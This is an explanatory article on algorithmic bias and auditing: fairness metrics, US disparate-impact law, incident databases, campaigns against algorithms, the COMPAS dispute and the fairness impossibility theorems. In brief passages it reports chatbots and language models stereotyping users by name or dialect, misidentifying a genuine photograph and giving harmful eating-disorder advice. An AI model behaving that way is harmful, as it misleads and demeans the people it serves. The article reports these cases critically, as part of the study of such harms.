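# Controversies created by machine-learning systems and the audits that detect them

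## What a learned system decides and how an audit measures it

A learned system is software that scores, sorts or generates using a rule that a computer fitted to past data, where a programmer would once have written the rule. Employers use these systems to rank job applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies to decide whom to investigate, police forces to match faces, and online platforms to pick who sees an advertisement. Many of these systems have caused public disputes over whom they harm. An audit systematically tests a system's behaviour or effects against a stated standard. Audits by insiders and outsiders have supplied much of the evidence in these disputes.

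In 1996, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum traced bias in computer systems to social institutions that predate the system, technical constraints, and the circumstances in which people come to use it. The problem drew wider attention in 2016, when ProPublica journalists reported that software used across the United States to predict reoffending was biased against racial minorities.

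### From old records to a decision

A hypothetical benefits agency receives more applications than its investigators can check, and it has five years of old cases on file. Each case is a row in a table. Most columns are inputs: household size, declared income, number of employers in the past year, missing documents, and postcode. One column is the target, the recorded quantity that the model has to predict. Here it is whether an investigator recorded an overpayment.

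The fitting procedure begins with arbitrary weights on the inputs. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for every old case, compares the scores with the recorded results, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the total error. After many thousands of rounds the weights settle, and the agency has a formula that gives each new application a score, say 0.63. Ideally, about 63 in every 100 applications with that score turn out to contain an overpayment.

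Managers at the agency have to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions. It might be 0.5, or whatever level produces as many files as the investigators can handle. The agency flags each application at or above the threshold and sends it to an investigator, while the applicant waits for the money. The agency pays the rest without further checks.

### Where a harm can enter

Suppose the investigators spent most of those five years in one district because a telephone tip line was popular there. The records would then hold many overpayments from that district and few from elsewhere, even if the true rates were the same. A group can also be nearly absent from the sample. Birhane points out that some fitting procedures treat all errors equally, so the majority's errors dominate the total. If a group supplies 5% of the rows, a model can be wrong about every member of that group and still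 be 95% accurate overall.

The target can mislead because "an investigator recorded an overpayment" covers people who misread a form as well as people who committed fraud. A model could predict that column very well and still send investigators mainly to people who struggle with paperwork. The agency's accuracy figures would not reveal this, because they are calculated from the same column. Audits of patient records later found a real case of a wrong target. Inputs can also mislead, since "number of employers" may be reliable for salaried staff but badly wrong for day labourers.

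Changing the threshold changes who is flagged, even if the model stays the same. If the agency hires more investigators and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, it will catch more overpayments but also stop more honest applicants. If one group's scores cluster just below 0.5, most of the new flags will fall on that group.

The last step is a caseworker's decision. One caseworker may treat a flag as a reason to investigate and another as proof of guilt, while a third may approve applicants who sound plausible on the telephone. The results of their work also become part of the next round of training data. The agency finds out whether the applications it investigates were accurate but learns almost nothing about those it pays without investigation, so a district with many flags continues to record many overpayments.

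### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Leaving race and sex out of the inputs is a less effective precaution than one might expect, and simple arithmetic shows why.

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of group B lives in an eastern district, compared with a tenth of group A. The model flags 55% of applicants from the east and 5% of everyone else, at the same rates for both groups. That produces 300 flags in group B (275 in the east and 25 elsewhere) and 100 in group A (55 in the east and 45 elsewhere). Group B gets three times as many flags even though group membership is not an input to the model and address is the only input related to it.

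The postcode is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. Deleting it may not help much either, because several weak hints (type of employer, household size, the language of the form) can together identify a group about as well as one strong hint. Text also carries such hints. Birhane cites research from 2024 in which large language models made racist associations about African Americans from dialect alone.

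A developer also cannot simply delete every variable that correlates with the group. People with several employers may make more reporting mistakes because their income changes every month. If group B has more such people, the number of employers is both a proxy for group membership and a sound predictor of mistakes. Arguments about a particular system are often about whether its users may rely on such a variable. Leaving group membership out of the records also hinders audits, because an agency needs it to calculate the figures that follow.

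### Counting the errors

Suppose someone has established the truth about all 2,000 applications. Each falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged it and whether it contained an overpayment.

| | A: overpayment | A: none | B: overpayment | B: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 180 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 760 | 220 | 480 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 400 | 600 |

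The usual measures are all ratios of these cells. The favourable outcome here is not being flagged, and in hiring it would be advancing to the next round.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | favourable outcomes ÷ all members of the group | 900/1,000 = 90% | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1.00 | 70/90 = 0.78 |
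| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ all applications without an overpayment | 40/800 = 5% | 120/600 = 20% |
| False negative rate | missed overpayments ÷ all overpayments | 140/200 = 70% | 220/400 = 55% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 40/100 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |

A manager at the agency could point to the last row and call the system even-handed, because 40% of flags are wrong in both groups. An honest applicant from group B could object that the false positive rate is four times as high for group B as for group A. Both figures are correct, and mathematicians have proved that measures like these generally conflict when the groups differ in how often the predicted trait occurs.

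The impact ratio depends on which outcome counts as favourable. The model flags group B three times as often as group A, but the ratio of the rates at which the two groups avoid a flag is 0.78, which makes the disparity look much smaller. If the model flagged only 1% of group A and 3% of group B, the threefold difference would remain but the impact ratio would rise to 0.98. The ratio can therefore hide most of the disparity in a rare and serious outcome, such as a fraud investigation.

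A real agency would also not have the whole table. From its ordinary records, it would learn the truth only about the 400 flagged applications, which is enough to calculate the false discovery rate. For the false positive and false negative rates, it also needs the truth about the 1,600 applications that the model passed, which it can estimate only by investigating a random sample of them.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

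US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An agency would be doing this if it added 0.1 to the score of every applicant in group B, or if it chose postcode as an input in order to target group B. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than others, whatever its makers intended. The postcode model is an example if nobody chose postcode for its effect on group B.

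Disparate impact entered employment law in 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts that the employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

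How large a gap deserves attention? EEOC (1978), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, answered with the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that it adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's 0.78 would fall just short. (The comparison with benefits is only an analogy, since the guidelines concern employment.)

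The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants, so it needs a significance test alongside it. If the example had only ten applicants per group, with nine passing in group A and seven in group B, the ratio would still be 0.78, but only four people would be flagged. If those four flags were assigned at random among the twenty applicants, one group would get at least three of them 58% of the time. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same pass rates, the gap between the rates is about eleven times the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), which is too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

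Large numbers produce the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 90% and 88%, the ratio is 0.98, which passes the rule. But the gap is about fourteen standard errors wide, and 2,000 more people in one group were rejected. The EEOC's guidelines cover both situations. A gap smaller than the rule requires can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For small employers, the EEOC suggests looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in use elsewhere.

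Even a large and statistically solid gap does not prove unlawful discrimination. A recruiting drive can bring in an unusual pool of applicants and lower a group's selection rate, an exception that EEOC's text itself makes. And under Title VII the gap only opens the case, which runs in three steps according to the Office of Legal Counsel:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes the disparate impact.
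2. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact from the racial make-up of different jobs and told the workers to identify the practice responsible. An auditor of a hiring model must likewise isolate the model's effect, because a lopsided workforce may result more from who applied, or from the interviews, than from the model. Under the guidelines, if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, agencies will not usually examine its individual parts, so a skewed screening model can go unexamined when later stages compensate for it.

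There is now a dispute over whether impact without intent should create liability at all. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities. Its main example is New Haven, where the fire department threw out a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office treats disparate impact as only a means of detecting probable intent, and it presumes that tests and background checks are job-related. The worry about incentives is serious, but it concerns what an employer does with a measured gap and gives no reason to doubt the measurement.

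The statute has not changed. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained in July that withdrawing the guidelines would remove the accepted method of validating a test, but private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, a brief item in a trade outlet, reports that the EEOC withdrew them by a 2–1 vote on 8 December 2026. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covered another 2–1 vote that day, which ended the yearly collection of workforce figures from large companies. NPR noted that those figures seldom proved discrimination but were often among the first things investigators looked at.

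The federal position is even narrower outside employment. A state benefits agency that takes federal money is covered by Title VI of the same act. The National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) describes the December 2025 rule that removed disparate impact from the Justice Department's Title VI regulations. The agency in the example could have an impact ratio of 0.78 and face no federal claim under those regulations unless someone showed that it intended to discriminate.

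### Who carries out an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more strictly than everyday speech does, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, done for accountability. A developer's staff can carry one out if they work separately from the team that built the system. A study of fairness that examines no particular system does not qualify.

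An audit can have four stages, though not every audit goes through them all. For a benefits model, auditors would first identify a possible problem, perhaps from complaints by applicants who waited weeks for money. They would then choose a standard, such as equal false positive rates or the four-fifths rule, and measure the model against it. Finally, they would take the results to someone able to act on them: the agency, a regulator, a court or the public.

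Auditors with more access to a system tend to be less independent of the company behind it. Developers can examine the code, the training data and the records of use, but they are judging their own employer's product. A hired auditor may get similar access but is usually paid by the company it examines. Birhane and colleagues therefore class hired firms as internal auditors, including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. Regulators can demand records, and some jurisdictions now oblige companies to commission audits. Journalists and academics choose their own targets but often have only black-box access, meaning that they can only submit inputs and see outputs. Companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods. Users have the least access, but they may be the first to notice that something is wrong, and they can pool what a system has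 shown them.

Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a ban. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups.

Evidence about learned systems comes from collections of reported cases, mathematical proofs about the measures themselves, records of real decisions on patients and job applicants, and welfare fraud models that outsiders could examine along with their code and case files. Researchers have also tested face recognition on labelled photographs, given language models pairs of inputs that differ in a single detail, probed online platforms from outside, and searched for harms that nobody had thought to list. The newest evidence comes from audits that laws now require.

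## What collections of cases show about the kinds of controversy

There is no complete record of the harms that machine-learning systems have caused. Researchers have reviewed published studies, and volunteers and institutions have gathered news reports. Each method picks up some kinds of dispute more easily than others.

### Reviews of published research

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed audits of systems already in public use. A search of Scopus, a database of academic literature, returned 503 unique records, and Bandy discarded 416 after reading the titles and abstracts. Bandy then read the other 87 in full, along with 36 papers from other sources, and kept 62. Most of the papers excluded at this step dealt with theory, systems the public never interacts with, or users' opinions. Bandy sorted the 62 audits by the main problem each one tested for.

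| Problem | Meaning | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Presenting media in a way that obscures the underlying reality, such as search results that favour one party | 29 |
| Discrimination | Treating or affecting people differently by race, sex, age, location or class | 21 |
| Misjudgement | Making wrong predictions or classifications, whoever they affect | 7 |
| Exploitation | Misusing sensitive personal information or other people's content | 5 |

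Bandy put each audit in only one category, although a wrong prediction can also discriminate. The boundaries between the categories were unclear at first. When a second person independently sorted 12 of the audits, the two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After Bandy revised the scheme, they agreed completely on another 12. Distortion was the most common category, probably because search engines are easy to test from outside; 18 of the 29 distortion audits examined search. Only four of the 62 audits covered criminal justice.

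The survey by Birhane and colleagues is much larger, covering 341 papers, but not all of them test a particular system. Some study training data or whole settings such as child welfare services, and others comment on auditing itself. The team read five years of proceedings from selected computing conferences and ran keyword searches in two larger libraries. Among the audits of particular products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mention some form of the word "bias" and 14% mention "accountability". Among other auditors, journalists also looked for fraud, and civil society groups looked for censorship, hate speech and deceptive claims, so the kinds of harm that audits find depend partly on who conducts them.

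Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, collected descriptions of harm from 172 papers and frameworks, most of them from computing research. They grouped these descriptions under five headings:

- Representational harms demean, stereotype or erase a social group.
- Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or money.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some groups.
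- Interpersonal harms include harassment, loss of privacy and loss of control over one's life.
- Societal harms affect whole institutions, cultures or environments.

The first three headings are the established ones in fairness research, but they cover only 35 of the themes the team initially noted. Interpersonal harms cover 66 and societal harms 68. These numbers reflect the variety of what researchers have described, not how many people are affected. Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that their sources mostly share a Eurocentric outlook, and that a ready-made list can discourage developers from imagining harms it omits.

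### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public archive of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly from the press, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the archive recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. By mid-November 2026, its numbering had reached Incident 1828.

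The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had a total of about 18,935 entries that same month, about ten times as many. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to pick out cases from news in many languages. It also includes hazards, which are events that might lead to harm later. Hazards listed on one day in November included a forecast that automation could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts.

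Neither total measures how often harm occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that a harm must pass through to reach a database. For example, someone has to recognise that AI was responsible, and the facts have to reach someone who will report them. The losses multiply across the filters. If half of the people harmed realised that software was involved, a fifth of those complained, and a journalist covered a tenth of the complaints, only one case in 100 would reach the database. The paper's example of a harm that goes unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral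 is much more likely to be recorded.

Editors' choices also affect which cases a collection contains. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them by theme and lists 25 under political manipulation, 14 of which concern Kosovo. Fake election videos there had prompted Atherton to search back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific contributor often supplies most of them, and one such contributor described stopping when new articles became repetitive or time ran out.

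The rise from 233 to 362 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each mishap also becomes less newsworthy as people get used to the technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect, but does not measure either.

Some harms hardly ever reach these archives. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that its two databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss damage that builds up gradually, such as a fall in the value of artists' work. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, had the same difficulty capturing emotional dependence on chatbots. Every account in its collection came from an adult or an institution. *Whose Risks Count?*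 (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that the record is also skewed towards large English-speaking companies.

Discrimination is especially hard to find in the news. In Atherton's batch, 27 entries involve scams and impersonation, while employment, pricing and profiling together account for five. Scam victims eventually notice the missing money, but a rejected job applicant sees one rejection and cannot tell how the system treated everyone else. Detecting discrimination requires comparing many decisions, which is why audits find so much of it that the press does not.

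A well-documented incident does prove that a kind of harm happens. Many entries, however, still rest on a lawsuit or a single report.

### Seven kinds of harm

Together, the reviews and archives cover seven broad kinds of complaint. The most familiar is that a system gives jobs, money or services to some groups more than others. One entry on Atherton's list concerns layoffs at Meta in May 2026, in which an AI-assisted process allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees on protected leave.

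A product can also be open to everyone but work badly for some users. Stanford HAI reports that several leading language models lost close to half their accuracy on a test of commonsense reasoning when the questions were in a regional Slovenian dialect instead of standard Slovenian.

A system can produce stereotyped output without anyone losing a job or a payment. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) cites a finding that a GPT model was more likely to recommend the film *Black Panther* to users whose names suggested that they were Black, and *Little Women* to users with women's names.

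Some controversies involve false accusations. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users of the chat platform over harmless images. Police have also arrested people after mistaken face recognition matches.

Complaints about privacy and consent often involve systems that worked as intended. The OECD monitor recorded in November 2026 that an employee of South Korea's procurement agency had uploaded photographs of 189 committee members' faces to ChatGPT while developing an AI system. Sexual images made without consent are a much more intimate violation. In April 2026, school students in Tasmania reportedly used AI to make pornographic images of female classmates. Atherton's batch contains 12 entries on sexual images and related abuse, several from schools.

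Distorted information can make real events look false. In March 2026, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard as one from an unrelated disaster. The photograph was taken after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The last kind of complaint is about decisions that nobody can explain or contest. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, describe an older case from Arkansas, where an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When one recipient asked why, nobody in the state could give a reason. In a 2026 case on Atherton's list, hiring tools made by Eightfold AI allegedly scored job applicants in secret, which would make it hard for applicants to dispute their scores.

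Shelby and colleagues' categories cover all seven. They count sexual images as technology-facilitated violence, and being unable to challenge a decision as loss of control. Neither clearly fits any of Bandy's four problems, perhaps because outside audits mostly examine a system's outputs, and much less often how people use it or whether anyone can appeal its decisions.

### Whether a system works and whether it should exist

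Some of these disputes are about performance. Speakers of a Slovenian dialect would have few complaints if the models worked as well for them as for everyone else, and Discord's banned users wanted a filter that made fewer mistakes. Other disputes are about legitimacy, or whether anyone should use such a system for a given purpose at all. Residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex, fought their landlord's plan to control the entrance with face recognition. Greater accuracy would not have settled that dispute, because a system that recognised every tenant would have made them easier to track.

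Johnson and colleagues make the same point about surveillance in general, that a more effective tool may put more people in prison or separate more families. Bandy suggests abolishing algorithms in much of criminal justice instead of auditing them, and cites a satirical proposal by Keyes and colleagues for a "fair, accountable, and transparent" algorithm that chooses which elderly people to grind into nutrient slurry. Such an algorithm could pass the four-fifths rule by choosing victims at the same rate from every group.

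The satire works because everyone rejects the purpose, but real cases are seldom that clear. Police unions in the United States have lobbied against bans on face recognition, and Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Indian respondents supported its use to identify protesters. Abolishing an algorithm also leaves open what should replace it. If a court drops a risk score, a judge still has to decide, and that judge's errors may be just as uneven and much harder to count. The Arkansas recipient wanted human assessors back anyway, which is reasonable even if they are no more accurate, since one can ask a person for reasons. Measurements can inform such an argument, for example by showing that a tool hardly works, but they cannot determine how much surveillance a city should accept.

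Comparing groups does not settle every dispute about performance either. Suppose a moderation system wrongly bans 2% of honest users in every group. Comparing false positive rates would show no disparity, yet a service with ten million honest users would ban 200,000 of them. Bandy's misjudgement category includes real errors of this sort. In one audit, 183 people checked what data brokers had told advertisers about them, and 40% of the attributes were "not at all accurate". Some people the brokers listed as corporate executives were unemployed.

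Cha argues that members of the same group may disagree about what harms them. One user may welcome a suggestion of food from their own culture, while another finds it reductive. The first may come to agree with the second after months of similar suggestions from a chatbot that remembers past conversations. A one-off test that averages over groups would miss both the disagreement and the change. Cha argues from examples and does not measure how common such harms are. The paper also excludes slurs and explicit stereotypes. People broadly agree about those, so ordinary audits remain useful for detecting them.

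Group comparisons work best for unequal allocation and unequal service.

### What makes organisations stop

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including some systems with hand-written rules. They searched three incident databases, consulted experts and looked for cases outside the United States, which make up 16 of the 40. For each case they built a timeline from news articles, court documents and other public material. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use.

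The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped a phase or returned to an earlier one:

1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate the effect of a proposed algorithm.
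3. Dissemination: the critics take their evidence to a wider audience through the press, social media or protests.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, often with a denial. When a user published harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, keeps it or drops it, or a court or regulator intervenes.
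6. Death: the owner winds the system down, and the people it harmed may seek redress.

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Few explained why, but those who did usually mentioned harm. Publicity seems to have mattered a lot. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to halt a tool that predicted child maltreatment, although the pilot had been running for four years. Owners responded sooner to criticism that spread widely online, and seldom ended a system over complaints they settled in private. Large audits also helped, since organisations that suspended face recognition often cited one.

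Courts and regulators could stop an owner who refused to cooperate, but they took much longer, often several years. The Arkansas algorithm was in use for three years before a state court struck it down. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over a similar system.

The 60% success rate in these 40 cases may not hold for campaigns in general, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct. Campaigns that nobody covered had little chance of being included. Nearly every case in the sample had some publicity, so its effect is hard to judge. They counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it, as with PredPol, policing software that dozens of departments had used. They also suspect that owners had unstated motives for abandoning systems, such as pressure from shareholders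 or poor financial prospects.

Stopping a system seldom undid its past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at the applicants their software had rejected, and agencies did not reopen child welfare cases. The United Kingdom was an exception. After protests in 2020, exam boards replaced all the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

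## What mathematics proves about measures of fairness

Two auditors can analyze the same records without arithmetic errors and still disagree about whether a system discriminates. This happened in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Researchers later proved that no imperfect tool could have met both sides' standards of fairness, because the groups being compared had different recorded rates of reoffending.

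### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, a company since renamed Equivant, developed COMPAS. Defendants answer a questionnaire after their arrest, and the software gives them scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its journalists tested the tool. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth with criminal records up to April 2016. In a sample of 400, 3.75% of the records had errors. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but not traffic tickets or missed court dates.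 They treated a medium or high score as a flag and filled in the four-cell table for each group.

| | Black: reoffended | Black: did not | White: reoffended | White: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

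Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. It compared defendants who had received the same label. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Among those with low scores, the figures were 35% and 29%. These small gaps run in the opposite direction from ProPublica's, so on this reading COMPAS was, if anything, a little lenient towards Black defendants.

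Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also criticized the investigation. They pointed out that Northpointe had designed the scale for people on probation, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair complaint about Broward County's use of the scale, but an audit of the county's practice had to look at the people the county scored. They also objected to merging medium scores with high ones. ProPublica had tried counting only high scores as flags, and the ratio between the two false positive rates grew from about two to about three. The critics had a stronger objection to one of the regressions. The journalists had inferred a racial difference from a result with a p-value of 0.0578, which is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

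For their own test, Flores and colleagues followed the standards of educational and psychological testing and checked whether a given COMPAS score predicted the same outcome in every group. The reoffending rates were nearly equal, at 56% for Black and 53% for white defendants rated medium risk, and 75% and 73% for those rated high risk.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the data that everyone involved had missed. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so they covered less than two years for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. The journalists had dropped these people if they did not reoffend but kept the 998 who did. Removing the 998 lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Northpointe's figures, the shares of flagged defendants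 who reoffended, fall to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Northpointe had accused the journalists of ignoring the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. ProPublica answered that it had accounted statistically for the difference in base rates between groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how much that difference matters, using an equation that links the base rate (*p*) to the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). The PPV is the share of flagged people who have the predicted trait, or one minus the false discovery rate.

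In a group of *N* people, *Np* have the trait. The tool misses a share FNR of them and correctly flags the other *Np*(1−FNR). Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. They fall on the *N*(1−*p*) people who do not have the trait, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

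FPR = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The equation holds for any tool and any group in which the tool makes at least one correct flag, because it only rearranges the four cells. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct, in which case both are zero. A worked example has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups.

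| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People with the trait | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |

A developer could lower group 1's false positive rate to 13.3% and keep its PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then correctly flag only 100 of the 500 people it was meant to find in that group, while wrongly flagging about 67 others. Alternatively, the developer could give both groups a false positive rate of 20% and leave the FNR unchanged. Then 75% of flags would be correct in group 1 but only 50% in group 2, so anyone acting on a flag would have good reason to take it less seriously for group 2.

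The same equation shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. In ProPublica's table, the false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates (51% against 39%), 1.38 from the larger share of Black reoffenders that COMPAS caught (72% against 52%), and 0.85 from its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants. If the tool's PPV and FNR had been identical for both groups, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

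### The theorem for scores

Many tools produce a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for these tools. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the trait, and this holds in each group separately.
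2. Balance for the negative class: people without the trait have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people with the trait have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together in only two situations. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the tool predicts perfectly.

A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the trait and *y* the average for people with it. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy *p* = (1−*p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−*y*). For base rates of 50% and 25%, this gives *x* = 1−*y* and *x* = (1−*y*)/3. Both hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so the tool must give everyone with the trait a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

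Even when base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy all three conditions and still be useless. If it gives everyone the same score, equal to the shared base rate, it meets the conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that their theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, including human judgement, so scrapping COMPAS would not remove the conflict.

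As Chouldechova notes, a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs once someone sets a threshold, because one group may have more people far above it. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows how to turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive values. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, those values differ by at most twice the largest calibration error, so scores that are off by up to 3 percentage points produce a gap of no more than 6.

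### What the theorems leave open

Under the theorems, one gap can narrow without another widening. If better data raise the PPV in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.8 and lower the FNR from 0.4 to 0.2 in both groups, the false positive rates fall from 40% and 13.3% to 20% and 6.7%. The gap between them halves and no other gap opens, though group 1's rate is still three times group 2's. COMPAS had plenty of room for this kind of improvement. According to ProPublica, when one of two defendants reoffended and the other did not, COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher score only about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

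The conflict also shrinks when base rates are close. With base rates of 30% and 25%, and the original PPV and FNR, the false positive rates are 17.1% and 13.3%. Many agencies could accept a gap of that size. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets that found many models satisfying several incompatible measures to within small gaps. Such models become easier to find as prediction improves, according to work cited in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). That paper also shows that the conflict need not carry over to predictions of a quantity, such as a patient's costs. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it shows only that the situation must approach one of the two exceptions as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. It does not rule out gaps of a few points.

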